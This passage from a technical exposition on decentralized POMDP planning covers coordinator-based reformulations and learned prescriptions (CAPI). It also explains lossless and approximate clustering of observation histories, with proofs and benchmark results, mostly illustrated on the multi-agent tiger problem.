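This success comes partly from convexity and partly from merging histories that carry the same information. Without merging, the solver took 28.6 seconds instead of 0.4 on the three-stage tiger problem, and it could not get beyond horizon 4 on any benchmark.

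### How large the rewritten problem is

The rewritten problem is still hard, even though it has a single decision maker. The distribution $\sigma_t$ has one entry for every combination of state and joint observation history, whereas the belief in an ordinary POMDP has one entry per state, however long the task lasts. In the tiger problem, $\sigma_t$ has $2 \times 4^t$ entries, which is 2 at stage 0 and 524,288 at stage 9.

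The set of actions grows much faster. A POMDP solver normally compares every action at each step, and a lone agent in front of the two doors has three. The team's planner has to choose among $3^{2 \cdot 2^t}$ decision rules, or about 10⁴⁸⁸ at stage 9. Since the rewritten problem has the same optimal plans as the original, finding one is still NEXP-hard in the worst case.

Merging past policies does not change this rate of growth. By the same count as before, the tiger problem has about 290 million different distributions at stage 4, far fewer than the 2 × 10¹⁴ past policies but still too many to handle one at a time. Storing the distributions also takes a lot of memory. In Oliehoek's experiments, the program exceeded its 2 GB memory limit at stage 3 in the trash-collecting, firefighting and small-grid problems.

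The rewritten problem can be much smaller when each agent has its own local state that the others can't influence and the agents' observations together reveal the full state. An optimal policy then needs only each agent's latest observation, so the planner can drop the histories and keep only a distribution over states. Dibangoye and colleagues note that this structure lowers the complexity from NEXP to NP.

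### A coordinator who knows what everyone knows

So far the agents have shared nothing during the task, but in many systems they share some information, such as old sensor readings or the actions they have taken. Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012), in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, showed how a planner can use this shared information. They divide each agent's information into a common part, which all agents have and remember, and a private part. They then imagine a coordinator who sees only the common part. At each stage, the coordinator gives each agent a prescription, a rule that maps the agent's private information to an action.

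The coordinator is fictitious. Its choices depend only on common information, so during the task each agent can compute the same prescriptions and apply its own. Conversely, any joint policy for the original team can be rewritten as a coordinator's policy, because each agent's policy becomes a prescription once the common information is fixed. The two problems therefore have the same optimal value.

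The coordinator faces a POMDP. The hidden state consists of the state of the world and all private information, the actions are prescriptions, and the observations are whatever the agents add to the common information. Its belief is the distribution

$$\Pi_t(s, m) = P(s^t = s, m^t = m \mid \text{common information at stage } t),$$

where $m$ lists the private information of all agents. If the agents share nothing, this is the planner's problem from before, in which $\Pi_t$ is the same as $\sigma_t$. If they share everything at once, no private information is left and $\Pi_t$ is the joint belief. With a delay of one stage, only the latest observations are private, and choosing prescriptions leads to the small games used to compute QBG. *Decentralized stochastic control* (2013) lists earlier versions of the approach for delayed, periodic and other kinds of sharing.

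Nayyar and colleagues also prove that agents can act optimally using only their private information and $\Pi_t$, without the rest of the common information. Considering one agent at a time could not have proved this, because an agent whose partner uses every detail of the common information may need the same details to predict the partner's actions. The details become unnecessary only if all agents stop using them at the same time.

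### Splitting a game by sharing one observation

Nayyar and colleagues illustrate the saving with a one-shot problem. Two agents both see one binary signal, and each also sees a private binary signal before choosing between two actions. Each agent can see four combinations of signals, so it has 2⁴ = 16 policies, and the two agents have 16² = 256 joint policies. A coordinator who sees only the shared signal gives each agent a prescription that maps its private signal to an action. Each agent has four possible prescriptions, so there are 16 pairs. The coordinator can solve the problem separately for each value of the shared signal, so it compares 16 + 16 = 32 pairs instead of 256 joint policies.

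The same thing happens in the tiger problem. Suppose both agents have listened twice, one stage is left, and the first agent has told its partner what it heard in the first round. The first agent has four possible histories, and the second has eight because it knows its own two sounds and one of its partner's. The unsplit game has 3¹² = 531,441 joint policies.

The shared sound splits this into two games, one for left and one for right. In each game, the first agent has two types, one for each possible second sound, and the second agent has four. That makes 3⁶ = 729 joint policies per game, or 1,458 in total. The two games are mirror images, so solving one is enough.

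If the shared sound came from the left, the best prescriptions are:

- The first agent opens the right door if its second sound also came from the left, and otherwise listens.
- The second agent opens the right door if both of its own sounds came from the left, and otherwise listens.

Neither agent opens the left door in this game, so they can no longer open different doors. The expected payoff is 10.22, compared with 9.19 if they share nothing. It rises to 12.8 if they share both sounds from the first round, and to 17.02 if they share all four.

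### Learning which prescriptions to use

Even with a coordinator, the number of prescriptions is exponential in the number of private histories. In *Trade Comm*, a small communication game, each of two players privately receives one of 12 items. The players take turns saying one of 12 words, then each secretly requests a trade. They earn 1 if both requests correctly name the two items, and 0 otherwise. There are 12¹², or about 9 trillion, ways to assign words to items for the first player's word alone.

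Sokota, Lockhart and colleagues (2021), in *Solving Common-Payoff Games with Approximate Policy Iteration*, introduced cooperative approximate policy iteration (CAPI), which learns to pick out promising prescriptions. Given the coordinator's belief, it works as follows:

1. A learned policy proposes a limited number of joint prescriptions. It stores separate action probabilities for each piece of private information, so it does not need an entry for every possible prescription.
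2. For each proposal, the algorithm computes the expected reward and the coordinator's next belief after each possible public observation. A neural network estimates the value of these beliefs.
3. The algorithm selects the proposal with the highest total and trains the policy and the network towards that result.

Comparing whole prescriptions in the second step helps the algorithm escape local optima in which no single change to the action probabilities would help.

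CAPI found an optimal policy for Trade Comm in 30 of 32 runs and came close in the other two. In a simplified version of the card game bridge with more than 50,000 states, it found an optimal policy in 18 of 32 runs. Five other learning methods, most of which train each agent separately, never found an optimal policy for either game. In Trade Comm, they had up to 100 million episodes, while CAPI had 2,000. However, each CAPI episode covers every branch that can occur rather than a single play of the game.

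An earlier algorithm, the Bayesian action decoder (BAD), which Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2019, applied the coordinator idea to a much larger game, two-player Hanabi. In this cooperative card game, players see each other's cards but not their own. BAD keeps its calculations manageable by treating parts of the private information as independent, and it plays Hanabi well. But Sokota and colleagues report that these approximations prevent it from solving a game small enough to solve by brute force. CAPI solves small games more reliably but can't handle one as large as Hanabi. Neither algorithm can guarantee an optimal policy or measure how far its result is from optimal, whereas FB-HSVI has an upper bound to compare its result with.

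### Agents that can communicate only sometimes

In many tasks, whether the agents can communicate depends on where they are and what they do. *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control* (Al-Husseini, Kochenderfer and Wray, 2026) models this with the semi-decentralized POMDP. Agents in contact put their histories on a shared blackboard and follow a joint policy based on its contents, while the others act on their own histories. The agents can therefore plan to move somewhere or do something in order to communicate.

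The researchers extended small-step multi-agent A\* to find optimal plans for such teams. When the agents share their histories, the search only has to consider the resulting joint belief, so it can reuse one calculation for all joint histories that lead to that belief. When the agents are out of contact, the search fixes one agent's action for one history at a time, as before.

They tested the method on variants of standard benchmarks and on a new problem in which an aircraft and a ship bring a patient to hospital. In the tiger variant, the agents have a 75% chance of sharing their histories whenever both listen. In firefighting, they can share them only when they go to the same house. The table gives the optimal values, with planning times in brackets:

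| Problem and horizon | No communication | Communication at some stages | Full communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger, 10 | 15.18 (271 s) | 34.72 (under 1 s) | 60.51 (under 1 s) |
| Firefighting, 5 | −7.07 (29 s) | −7.07 (49 s) | −6.98 (37 s) |
| Medical evacuation, 7 | 3.27 (2 s) | 6.36 (33 s) | 6.62 (1 s) |

In the tiger problem, occasional communication more than doubles the value and makes planning hundreds of times faster, because the agents rarely go long without sharing their histories. In the evacuation problem, the aircraft and the ship can communicate only in a few positions near the patient and the hospital, but they still achieve 96% of the value of full communication.

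Planning can also become slower. In one version of the Mars rover problem, the rovers could communicate near certain sites, but over six stages this did not improve the best plan. Finding the plan took 143 seconds instead of 4, because the search had to consider what the rovers would do both with and without contact. The general problem remains NEXP-complete, since it includes teams that can never communicate.

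## Merging histories without losing value

A planner can also shrink an individual game by merging some of an agent's types. In the tiger game after two rounds of listening, an agent that heard left and then right knows the same as one that heard right and then left. In *Lossless Clustering of Histories in Decentralized POMDPs*, Oliehoek, Whiteson and Spaan (2009) gave a criterion for finding such pairs and proved that merging them never lowers the best achievable value. The robot teams of Emery-Montemerlo and colleagues had already merged histories, but without this guarantee.

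### When two histories are equivalent

Two histories $\vec\theta_i^{\,a}$ and $\vec\theta_i^{\,b}$ of agent $i$ are probabilistically equivalent if they give the same joint distribution over the state and the other agents' histories:

$$P(s, \vec\theta_{-i} \mid \vec\theta_i^{\,a}) = P(s, \vec\theta_{-i} \mid \vec\theta_i^{\,b}) \quad \text{for every } s \text{ and } \vec\theta_{-i}.$$

The start distribution and the past policy determine these probabilities, and both are fixed within a single game.

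The criterion splits into two conditions. The agent's two histories must give the same probabilities for what the other agents have done and observed, $P(\vec\theta_{-i} \mid \vec\theta_i)$. The agent's two histories must also give the same joint belief, $P(s \mid \vec\theta_{-i}, \vec\theta_i)$, for every possible combination of the others' histories.

In the two-listen tiger game, LR and RL meet both conditions because they have identical rows in the prior and in the table of joint beliefs. No other pair of types is equivalent.

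### Why merging is safe

The proof must cover the rest of the task as well as the current action. A continuation $\gamma_i$ is a policy for agent $i$ from the current stage to the end. It gives an action now and one after every later sequence of observations. Let $V(s, \gamma_i, \gamma_{-i})$ be the team's expected reward from state $s$ if agent $i$ follows $\gamma_i$ and the other agents follow $\gamma_{-i}$.

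**Step 1: both histories give the same predictions about the others.** Fix any complete policies for the other agents that agree with the past policy. Each agent's own history then determines its continuation, so

$$P(s, \gamma_{-i} \mid \vec\theta_i) = \sum_{\vec\theta_{-i}} P(\gamma_{-i} \mid \vec\theta_{-i})\, P(s, \vec\theta_{-i} \mid \vec\theta_i).$$

The first factor does not depend on agent $i$'s history. The second is the same for $\vec\theta_i^{\,a}$ and $\vec\theta_i^{\,b}$ because these histories are equivalent, so the left-hand side is also the same for both.

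**Step 2: both histories have the same best responses.** If agent $i$ follows $\gamma_i$ after history $\vec\theta_i$, the expected reward from then on is

$$W(\gamma_i \mid \vec\theta_i) = \sum_{s} \sum_{\gamma_{-i}} P(s, \gamma_{-i} \mid \vec\theta_i)\, V(s, \gamma_i, \gamma_{-i}).$$

By step 1, every continuation has the same expected reward after $\vec\theta_i^{\,a}$ as after $\vec\theta_i^{\,b}$, so a continuation that is best after one is also best after the other, whatever policies the other agents use.

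**Step 3: some optimal joint policy treats the histories alike.** Take an optimal joint policy in which agent $i$ follows $\gamma^a$ after $\vec\theta_i^{\,a}$ and $\gamma^b$ after $\vec\theta_i^{\,b}$. These two histories contribute

$$P(\vec\theta_i^{\,a})\, W(\gamma^a) + P(\vec\theta_i^{\,b})\, W(\gamma^b)$$

to the expected reward from this stage on, where $W$ no longer needs to mention the history. If the agent uses whichever continuation has the higher $W$ after both histories, the sum cannot fall. The new joint policy is therefore also optimal.

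One can repeat step 3 for every group of equivalent histories, from the first stage to the last. Changing an agent's policy from stage $t$ onward does not change the past policy for stage $t$, so the equivalences at that stage still hold.

The criterion requires only the past policy, so it is useful during a search, when the planner is still choosing the later decision rules and needs a guarantee that holds for any it might choose. Nair and colleagues' multiagent belief state, by contrast, requires the partner's complete policy.

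### The merged game

To merge types $\theta_i^a$ and $\theta_i^b$, the planner replaces them with a new type $\theta_i^c$. For each combination of the other agents' types, it adds the prior probabilities:

$$P(\theta_i^c, \theta_{-i}) = P(\theta_i^a, \theta_{-i}) + P(\theta_i^b, \theta_{-i}).$$

The new payoff is the average of the old ones, weighted by these probabilities:

$$u\big((\theta_i^c, \theta_{-i}), a\big) = \frac{P(\theta_i^a, \theta_{-i})\, u\big((\theta_i^a, \theta_{-i}), a\big) + P(\theta_i^b, \theta_{-i})\, u\big((\theta_i^b, \theta_{-i}), a\big)}{P(\theta_i^a, \theta_{-i}) + P(\theta_i^b, \theta_{-i})}.$$

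Multiplying the new payoff by the new probability gives the sum of the two old contributions. Any joint policy in which agent $i$ takes the same action for both types therefore has the same expected payoff in the merged game as in the original. This is true even if the types are not equivalent. Equivalence also guarantees that the agent loses nothing by committing to the same action for both.

Averaging does not change the payoffs with QMDP, QPOMDP or QBG, because at a given stage these payoffs depend only on the joint belief and the joint action. For an upper bound that differs between equivalent histories, Oliehoek and colleagues use the lower of the two values instead of the average. Equivalent histories have the same optimal value, so the lower value is a valid upper bound for both, and it is tighter than the average.

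Merging LR and RL in the tiger game leaves each agent with three types: LL, mixed and RR. The new prior is:

| Agent 1 \ Agent 2 | LL | Mixed | RR |
|---|---|---|---|
| LL | 0.261 | 0.095 | 0.016 |
| Mixed | 0.095 | 0.065 | 0.095 |
| RR | 0.016 | 0.095 | 0.261 |

Merging LR and RL reduces the 16 joint types to 9. Each agent now has 3³ = 27 policies instead of 81, so there are 729 joint policies instead of 6,561. The 5,832 removed are those in which at least one agent acts differently after LR than after RL. The team optimum, worth 9.19, remains because in it both agents listen after either history.

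In the three-stage task with QPOMDP, using the merged game at the last stage reduces the number of partial plans from 6,651 to 9 + 81 + 729 = 819.

### Clustering one stage at a time

The planner can cluster equivalent histories without first listing every history, because equivalence carries over from one stage to the next. Listing them all would soon make clustering impractical. In the tiger problem, each agent has 512 observation histories at stage 9 and more than 500,000 at stage 19.

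Suppose $\vec\theta_i^{\,a}$ and $\vec\theta_i^{\,b}$ are equivalent, and agent $i$ takes the same action $a_i$ and receives the same observation $o_i$ after each. Oliehoek and colleagues call the resulting histories identical extensions and prove that they are equivalent too. Let the other agents use any decision rule $\delta_{-i}$, and let $\vec\theta_{-i}' = (\vec\theta_{-i}, a_{-i}, o_{-i})$ be their extended histories. Then

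$$P(s', \vec\theta_{-i}', o_i \mid \vec\theta_i, a_i) = \sum_{s} P(o_i, o_{-i} \mid a, s')\, P(s' \mid s, a)\, P(a_{-i} \mid \vec\theta_{-i}, \delta_{-i})\, P(s, \vec\theta_{-i} \mid \vec\theta_i).$$

Only the last factor depends on agent $i$'s earlier history, and it is the same for both. Conditioning on the observation means dividing by the probability of $o_i$. This probability is the sum of the left-hand side over $s'$ and $\vec\theta_{-i}'$, so it is also the same for both.

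The planner can therefore build the types for stage $t$ from the merged types of stage $t-1$. For a past policy whose latest joint policy is $\beta$, it works as follows:

1. For each agent, extend every merged type $\theta_i$ with the action $\beta_i(\theta_i)$ and with each possible observation.
2. Compute the prior and the joint belief for each combination of extended types, and look up the payoffs.
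3. Delete every type that has probability 0.
4. For each agent, compare the remaining types in pairs. If two types give the same probability for every state and every combination of the other agents' types, merge them.
5. Store the merged game, so that the search can extend it when it reaches the next stage.

Step 4 is still necessary because histories can become equivalent later. Suppose both agents listen three times. Extending the types LL, mixed and RR with one more sound gives each agent six types instead of the eight possible histories. LL followed by right can then be merged with a mixed history followed by left, since both contain two sounds from the left and one from the right. Similarly, RR followed by left can be merged with a mixed history followed by right, which leaves four types.

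As long as both agents keep listening, only the number of sounds from each side matters, and their order does not. An agent then has $t+1$ types at stage $t$ instead of $2^t$:

| Stage | Histories per agent | Types the planner compares | Types after merging | Joint policies after merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 81 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 729 |
| 3 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 6,561 |
| 4 | 16 | 8 | 5 | 59,049 |
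| 9 | 512 | 18 | 10 | 3.5 × 10⁹ |

At stage 4, the original game has 1.9 × 10¹⁵ joint policies.

Finding the merges takes little work by comparison. With at most $|\Theta_*|$ types per agent before merging, the planner compares up to $|\Theta_*|^2$ pairs for each of the $n$ agents. For each pair, it checks one number for every state and every combination of the other agents' types. The total cost is of the order

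$$n\, |\Theta_*|^{2}\, |\Theta_*|^{\,n-1}\, |\mathcal{S}|.$$

The number of checks is polynomial in the number of types, whereas the number of joint policies is exponential in it. For stage 9 of the tiger problem, the formula gives about 23,000 checks with 18 types per agent, but 537 million if each agent keeps all 512 histories. When there are many states, the planner can save time by first comparing the distributions over the other agents' types, and comparing joint beliefs only if these match.

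Oliehoek and colleagues prove that GMAA\* still finds an optimal plan with this form of clustering. The search skips only joint policies that treat equivalent histories differently, and by step 3 of the proof, at least one optimal joint policy treats them alike.

Clustering also makes the finished plan smaller. During the task, an agent can store only its current merged type instead of its entire history, and look up the next type after each observation.

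### How far clustering extends the search

In their paper on incremental clustering, Oliehoek and colleagues compared the same three versions of GMAA\* on problems other than firefighting, again with QBG and with limits of 2 GB of memory and one hour per run. The table gives search times in seconds, averaged over ten runs and excluding the time to compute the heuristic. A dash means the method had already failed at a shorter horizon.

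| Problem | Horizon | Basic search | With clustering | With clustering and incremental expansion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 4 | 563.09 | 0.27 | ≤ 0.01 |
| Tiger | 5 | out of memory | 21.03 | 0.02 |
| Tiger | 6 | – | out of memory | 46.43 |
| Trash collection | 4 | 713.41 | ≤ 0.01 | ≤ 0.01 |
| Trash collection | 60 | – | 9.70 | 6.00 |
| Trash collection | 70 | – | out of memory | 28.66 |
| Broadcast channel | 5 | 1.27 | ≤ 0.01 | ≤ 0.01 |
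| Broadcast channel | 900 | – | 9.57 | 11.11 |
| Navigation on a small grid | 4 | out of time | 1.77 | ≤ 0.01 |
| Hotel customers | 9 | – | 0.02 | ≤ 0.01 |
| Two robots pushing boxes | 3 | out of time | 0.11 | ≤ 0.01 |

Clustering alone makes the search about 2,000 times faster on the four-stage tiger problem. For trash collection, it extends the longest solvable horizon from 4 to 60. Incremental expansion, which generates the joint policies of a game one at a time, helps most on problems where the fewest histories can be merged.

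The sizes of the games explain most of these results. The search builds games for many past policies, so the numbers after merging are averages:

| Problem and horizon | Joint types at the last stage without merging | Average joint types at each stage with merging |
|---|---|---|
| Tiger, 5 | 256 | 1, 4, 9, 16, 40.43 |
| Small grid, 4 | 64 | 1, 4, 10.5, 20 |
| Pushing boxes, 3 | 625 | 1, 4, 25 |
| Hotel customers, 9 | 4.3 × 10⁹ | 1, 4, …, 4, 8, 16 |
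| Trash collection, 30 | 2.9 × 10¹⁷ | 1, then at most 4 |
| Broadcast channel, 30 | 2.9 × 10¹⁷ | 1 at every stage |
| Firefighting, 5 | 256 | 1, 4, 16, 64, 256 |
| Firefighting, 6 | 1,024 | 1, 1, 2, 3, 6, 10 |

In the tiger problem, the first four averages are the squares of 1, 2, 3 and 4, as expected if the agents have only listened. At the last stage, the average is above 25 because the search also considers past policies in which the agents sometimes open a door. After such policies, the number of sounds from each side is no longer enough to determine which histories can be merged.

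A modest reduction in types can save a lot of time. At stage 3 of the tiger problem, going from eight types per agent to five reduces the number of joint policies from 43 million to 59,049.

In the broadcast channel problem, two agents send messages over a shared channel, and the messages collide if both send at once. An observation gives information about which joint action the agents took, but none about the new state. At stage 0, each agent has one type, so the plan fixes the joint action and both agents already know it. The observation adds no information, so each agent's histories at stage 1 merge into one. The same argument applies at every later stage. Each game therefore has one joint type and four joint policies, and the optimal plan is a fixed sequence of joint actions. Without merging, each agent would have $2^{899}$ histories at the last of 900 stages.

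Even so, planning for a longer horizon does not always take longer. The search with clustering needed 11.63 seconds for 600 stages of this problem and 0.52 seconds for 700, and it ran out of memory at 800 but succeeded at 900. Since the games are the same size at every horizon, Oliehoek and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of nearly optimal plans that the search has to rule out.

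In the hotel problem, each agent has its own local state that the other cannot affect. Their types are therefore independent, and the condition on the other agents' histories always holds. The joint belief is also a product:

$$P(s_1, s_2 \mid \vec\theta_1, \vec\theta_2) = P(s_1 \mid \vec\theta_1)\, P(s_2 \mid \vec\theta_2).$$

Two histories are therefore equivalent whenever they give the same belief about the agent's own local state. In the hotel problem, each agent observes its local state exactly and there are four such states, so no game can have more than 4 × 4 = 16 joint types. The early games are smaller because, under good plans, the agents wait before sending customers to the hotel and so do not yet reach the states in which it is filling up. The planner finds all these merges without being given any information about the local states.

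In the firefighting problem, by contrast, no histories merge up to horizon 5. The search with clustering ran out of memory at horizon 5 but finished in 0.08 seconds at horizon 6. The best six-stage plan begins by sending both agents to the middle house, where together they are certain to put out the fire. Their observations there are then pure noise, so all their histories at stage 1 merge. With five stages, the best plan sends them to different houses, where their observations carry information. The optimal six-stage plan is also certain to put out every fire, so further stages add no penalty and the optimal value stays the same.

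Clustering also helped with larger teams. In a version of the firefighting problem where each agent can reach only two houses, the basic search could plan for up to five agents within 12 hours. The searches with clustering could plan for six agents, but only two stages ahead.

Other exact methods were usually slower. Oliehoek and colleagues compared clustering with an integer program for the whole task and two algorithms that build policies backwards from the last stage. Only one of these three could solve the four-stage tiger problem, and it took 2,286 seconds, while computing the QBG values and searching with clustering together took 0.30 seconds. One of the backward algorithms also uses lossless compression, but only on the values of policies. The policies themselves still list an action for every observation history.

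The hotel problem was an exception. The other backward algorithm solved it for 15 stages, while GMAA\* stopped at 9 because the heuristic took too much time or memory to compute. In nearly every local state of this problem, one action is better than all others, so the backward algorithm has few policies to keep.

Later exact planners still use the technique. In *Recursive Small-Step Multi-Agent A∗ for Dec-POMDPs* (2023), Koops, Jansen and colleagues use it to shorten a search in which each step fixes one agent's action for one history. Merging two of an agent's histories removes one step. If both agents keep listening, for example, stage 11 of the tiger problem takes 24 steps instead of 4,096. With merging and a tighter heuristic, they solved the tiger problem up to horizon 12 and trash collection up to horizon 1,500. In 2026, Al-Husseini and colleagues still described this planner as the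 state of the art among exact methods for Dec-POMDPs.

### Limits of exact equivalence

Many problems have few equivalent histories. When none can be merged, the planner loses only the time it spends comparing them, but the games keep growing. Koops and colleagues (2024) note that planning over long horizons remains hard even with clustering.

One reason is that the criterion is sufficient but not necessary. Types that meet it share a best response to every policy the other agents might use, but many more types may share a best response to a particular policy. For example, if the partner in the two-listen tiger game always opens the left door, the agent should do the same whatever it has heard, so all four of its types could merge. The planner cannot rely on this while it is still choosing the partner's policy.

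The criterion also does not take rewards into account. If two histories differ only in an observation about a part of the state that never affects the reward, they still give different distributions over states, so the planner keeps them apart.

Oliehoek and colleagues suggest a way to use merges that depend on the partner's policy. In alternating maximization, which improves one agent's policy at a time, the planner could start with a single type per agent. To improve an agent's policy, it would separate that agent's types, find the best action for each, and merge the types that have the same best action before moving on to the next agent.

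Equivalence also depends on the past policy, so merges found under one policy may not hold under another. Suppose again that both agents listen at stage 0. At stage 1, the first agent opens the right door if it heard the tiger on the left and listens otherwise, while the second always listens. The first agent's histories LL and LR are then equivalent, because opening the door resets the tiger's position and makes the next sound uninformative.

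LR and RL are no longer equivalent for the first agent, even though after both it should believe that the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door. The probability that its partner's first sound came from the left is 0.745 after LR and 0.5 after RL. None of the second agent's types are equivalent, so the game has 3 × 4 = 12 joint types instead of the 9 that remain when both agents listen twice. In general, one has to run the clustering algorithm to find out how much a problem shrinks.

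Requiring exact equality also causes trouble in a computer program, because computers usually store probabilities as floating-point numbers with limited digits, and rounding can make equal values look different. For example, in standard double precision, 0.1 + 0.2 comes out as 0.30000000000000004 rather than 0.3. The probabilities for LR and RL come from multiplying the same factors in a different order, so they may differ in the last digit, and the program would then fail to merge the two histories.

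A program can allow a small tolerance instead. If the tolerance is too small, the planner misses some merges and the search takes longer, but it still finds an optimal plan. If the tolerance is too large, the planner merges histories that are not equivalent and may lose value. Because the planner builds each game from the previous one, these errors can accumulate over the stages. In the 2009 experiments of Oliehoek and colleagues, a programming mistake sometimes prevented equivalent histories from being merged, which made some games larger than necessary but did not reduce the value of the plans.

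Even with exact arithmetic, a small change in the problem can stop two histories from being equivalent. Suppose the agents hear the tiger correctly with probability 0.85 in the first round and 0.86 in the second. An agent should then believe the tiger is on the left with probability 0.48 after LR and 0.52 after RL. If its partner opens a door only after two matching sounds, the agent should still listen in both cases, since opening either door has an expected reward of around −40. But LR and RL are no longer equivalent, so the game has 16 joint types again.

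## Merging histories approximately

The exact criterion keeps two histories separate even if their probabilities differ only slightly and merging them would reduce the team's expected reward little or not at all. A planner that gives up the guarantee of lossless merging can shrink any game, but it then needs another way to decide which histories to merge and to determine how much expected reward is lost.

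### Similar payoffs

In 2005, Emery-Montemerlo and colleagues added clustering to the forward pass that controlled their robots, merging histories with similar profiles of predicted reward. A type's profile lists the payoff of each joint action for each combination of the other agents' types, weighted by the combination's probability. If two types have the same profile, every action has the same expected payoff for both, whatever the other agents do.

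Wu, Zilberstein and Chen, in *Multi-Agent Online Planning with Communication*, describe the measure of similarity as the worst-case expected loss. One way to define such a loss uses $W(\theta_i, a_i)$, the payoff that agent $i$ expects from an action once it knows its type. For a given policy $\beta_{-i}$ of the others, merging types $\theta_i^a$ and $\theta_i^b$ loses

$$L(\beta_{-i}) = \sum_{x \in \{a,b\}} P(\theta_i^x) \max_{a_i} W(\theta_i^x, a_i) \;-\; \max_{a_i} \sum_{x \in \{a,b\}} P(\theta_i^x)\, W(\theta_i^x, a_i).$$

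In the first term, the agent can choose a different action for each type, while in the second it must choose one action for both. Because $\beta_{-i}$ is not yet known, the planner takes the largest loss over all the policies the others might use. Merging the two types can't lower the best value of the game by more than this maximum.

The planner can then merge types greedily. It starts with each type separate, repeatedly merges the pair with the smallest worst-case loss and recomputes the losses, and stops when the smallest loss exceeds a threshold.

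In the tiger game with an accuracy of 0.85 in the first round and 0.86 in the second, the worst-case loss from merging LR and RL is 0.13. It occurs if the partner always opens the door from which its latest sound came, which no sensible partner would do. If a sensible partner opens a door only after two matching sounds, the agent listens after both histories and loses nothing. Merging LL with the mixed histories would lose 2.86 against the same partner, because the agent would have to listen after LL. With a threshold of 1, the planner therefore stops at three types per agent, as it would if LR and RL were exactly equivalent.

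Emery-Montemerlo and colleagues report that clustering greatly reduced computation time and still gave a good approximation to the optimal policy, on a simple benchmark and in a real-time robot controller. But a threshold on the loss does not limit the number of types. Wu and colleagues point out that the method soon becomes intractable in problems with many states and observations if the robots go a long time without communicating.

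### What the loss bound leaves out

The worst-case loss is measured in the game's payoffs, which are usually heuristic estimates, so a small loss in the game may be a large loss in the task.

Suppose an agent sees a door code, 0 or 1, and has to enter it one stage later for a reward of 10. QMDP assumes that the agent will know the state by then, so the histories for both codes have an expected payoff of 10 and identical profiles. The planner merges the two histories at a computed loss of 0. If it then builds the next game from the merged type, the agent no longer knows the code and has to guess, which earns 5 on average.

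More accurate payoffs do not solve this problem, because an agent that has seen either code can earn 10 if it remembers which one it saw. The two types have the same value but need different actions later, and a payoff profile records only the value. The exact criterion would not merge them because they give different distributions over states.

One reply is to use the merged types only to choose the current action and to build the next game from the full histories. The loss is then bounded. Suppose that at stage $t$ merging lowers the best expected payoff by at most $\varepsilon_t$, and that each payoff differs from the value $Q^{\pi^*}$ under an optimal plan by at most $\eta_t$. The best policy of the merged game may look better than it is by $\eta_t$, and the optimal one may look worse than it is by $\eta_t$. The team therefore loses at most $\varepsilon_t + 2\eta_t$ at this stage. Replacing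 the rules of $\pi^*$ one stage at a time, as in the proof for the forward pass, gives

$$V(\pi^*) - V(\pi) \le \sum_{t=0}^{h-1} (\varepsilon_t + 2\eta_t).$$

If a heuristic is too high by the same amount everywhere, the error cancels and does not count towards $\eta_t$. The bound is still of limited use, because the planner rarely knows $\eta_t$ and must keep the full histories that made the games too large.

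Even without merging, a forward pass with QMDP does not guarantee the quality of the policy it finds. Robots that must act in real time need a reasonable policy quickly, and designers can measure how good it is afterwards.

### Same future policy

Wu and colleagues merge histories when the agent would act the same way from then on. They prove that this loses nothing if the policies the planner finds at each step are optimal for the rest of the task. This rule keeps the histories with the two door codes separate, because the agent will enter different digits.

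Finding the optimal future policy is as hard as solving the whole problem, so Wu and colleagues compare policies only over the next few stages. Their implementation uses a one-stage lookahead, treating two histories as similar if the agent takes the same action after both. From each group of similar histories, the planner keeps one at random and discards the rest. All agents use the same random seed, so they discard the same histories and continue to solve the same game.

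This rule keeps the games small however long the task lasts. Over 100 stages, the tiger problem has about 2²⁰⁰ joint histories. Under the rule, each agent keeps at most one history for each of its three actions, and the next observation extends these to at most six.

A planner that looks only one stage ahead can also discard information the team needs. Suppose the agents face the three-stage tiger problem, use QMDP payoffs and do not communicate. They listen at stage 0 and again at stage 1, whatever they heard first. Each agent's histories L and R lead to the same action, so the planner merges them and keeps one at random.

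If the planner keeps L for both agents, it plans the last stage as though both had heard the tiger on the left. The best policy for that game is to open the right door whatever the second sound is, and its apparent value is 17.89. But the agents are equally likely to have heard the tiger on either side, so the true value is −15. The same happens if the planner keeps R for both. If it keeps L for one and R for the other, the sounds cancel out and both agents listen, which has a value of −2. The average over the four ways of choosing which sounds to keep is −8.5, compared with 9.19 for agents that remember both sounds.

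Wu and colleagues acknowledge that errors may accumulate, and they use communication to correct them. An agent asks to communicate when its observation is inconsistent with the stored histories. The agents then share their true histories and start again from the resulting joint history. If the channel is unavailable, they keep using the stored histories until they can communicate. In the tiger example, an agent expects to hear the second sound on the right with probability 0.17. Whether it asks to communicate after hearing that sound depends on how unlikely an observation must be to count as inconsistent.

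*Online planning for multi-agent systems with bounded communication* (Wu, Zilberstein and Chen, 2011) is the longer journal article on this approach. Its aims are again to keep the agents coordinated with little or no communication and, where communication is possible, to get a high value from few messages.

### How errors build up, and when to start afresh

Approximate merging can lose information the agents need, or it can make the planner work with the wrong probabilities. Keeping one random history to represent several does both. In the example, the planner discarded the first sound but still computed probabilities as if that sound were known.

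The planner can avoid errors in its own value calculations by combining priors and payoffs as in exact clustering. For any policy that treats merged types alike, it can then carry the joint distribution over states and merged types from stage to stage without error and compute the policy's true value. The only remaining loss comes from the agents having less information to act on.

The information lost in merging can still add up over several stages. A merge that loses little value at one stage may join histories whose extensions would have been worth separating later, and the planner can't split them again if it has stored only the merged type. It should therefore return to the original histories when it changes the past policy, since the old merges may no longer be suitable. It can also start afresh after the agents communicate, because only one joint history remains, or after an event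 that makes earlier observations irrelevant. In the tiger problem, for example, when both agents are certain to open a door, what they heard before gives no information about the tiger's new position.

### Remembering only recent observations

A simpler approach is to fix in advance what the agents remember. With a sliding window of length $k$, an agent acts only on its last $k$ observations. It then has at most $|\mathcal{O}_i|^k$ types at any stage. In the tiger problem, a window of three sounds gives eight types, even at the last of 100 stages.

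The window can easily be too short. In the ordinary two-listen tiger game, both rounds have an accuracy of 0.85. If each agent remembers only its last sound, LL merges with RL and LR with RR, which leaves the team in the same position as after a single round of listening. The expected payoff is −12.2 if each agent opens the door opposite its last sound, and −5.8 if each opens the right-hand door after a sound from the left and otherwise listens. With two types per agent there are 81 joint policies, and the best is to always listen, so the best value falls from 9.19 to −2.

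After three rounds of listening, the best expected payoff depends on the memory as follows:

| What each agent remembers | Types per agent | Best expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Last sound | 2 | −2 |
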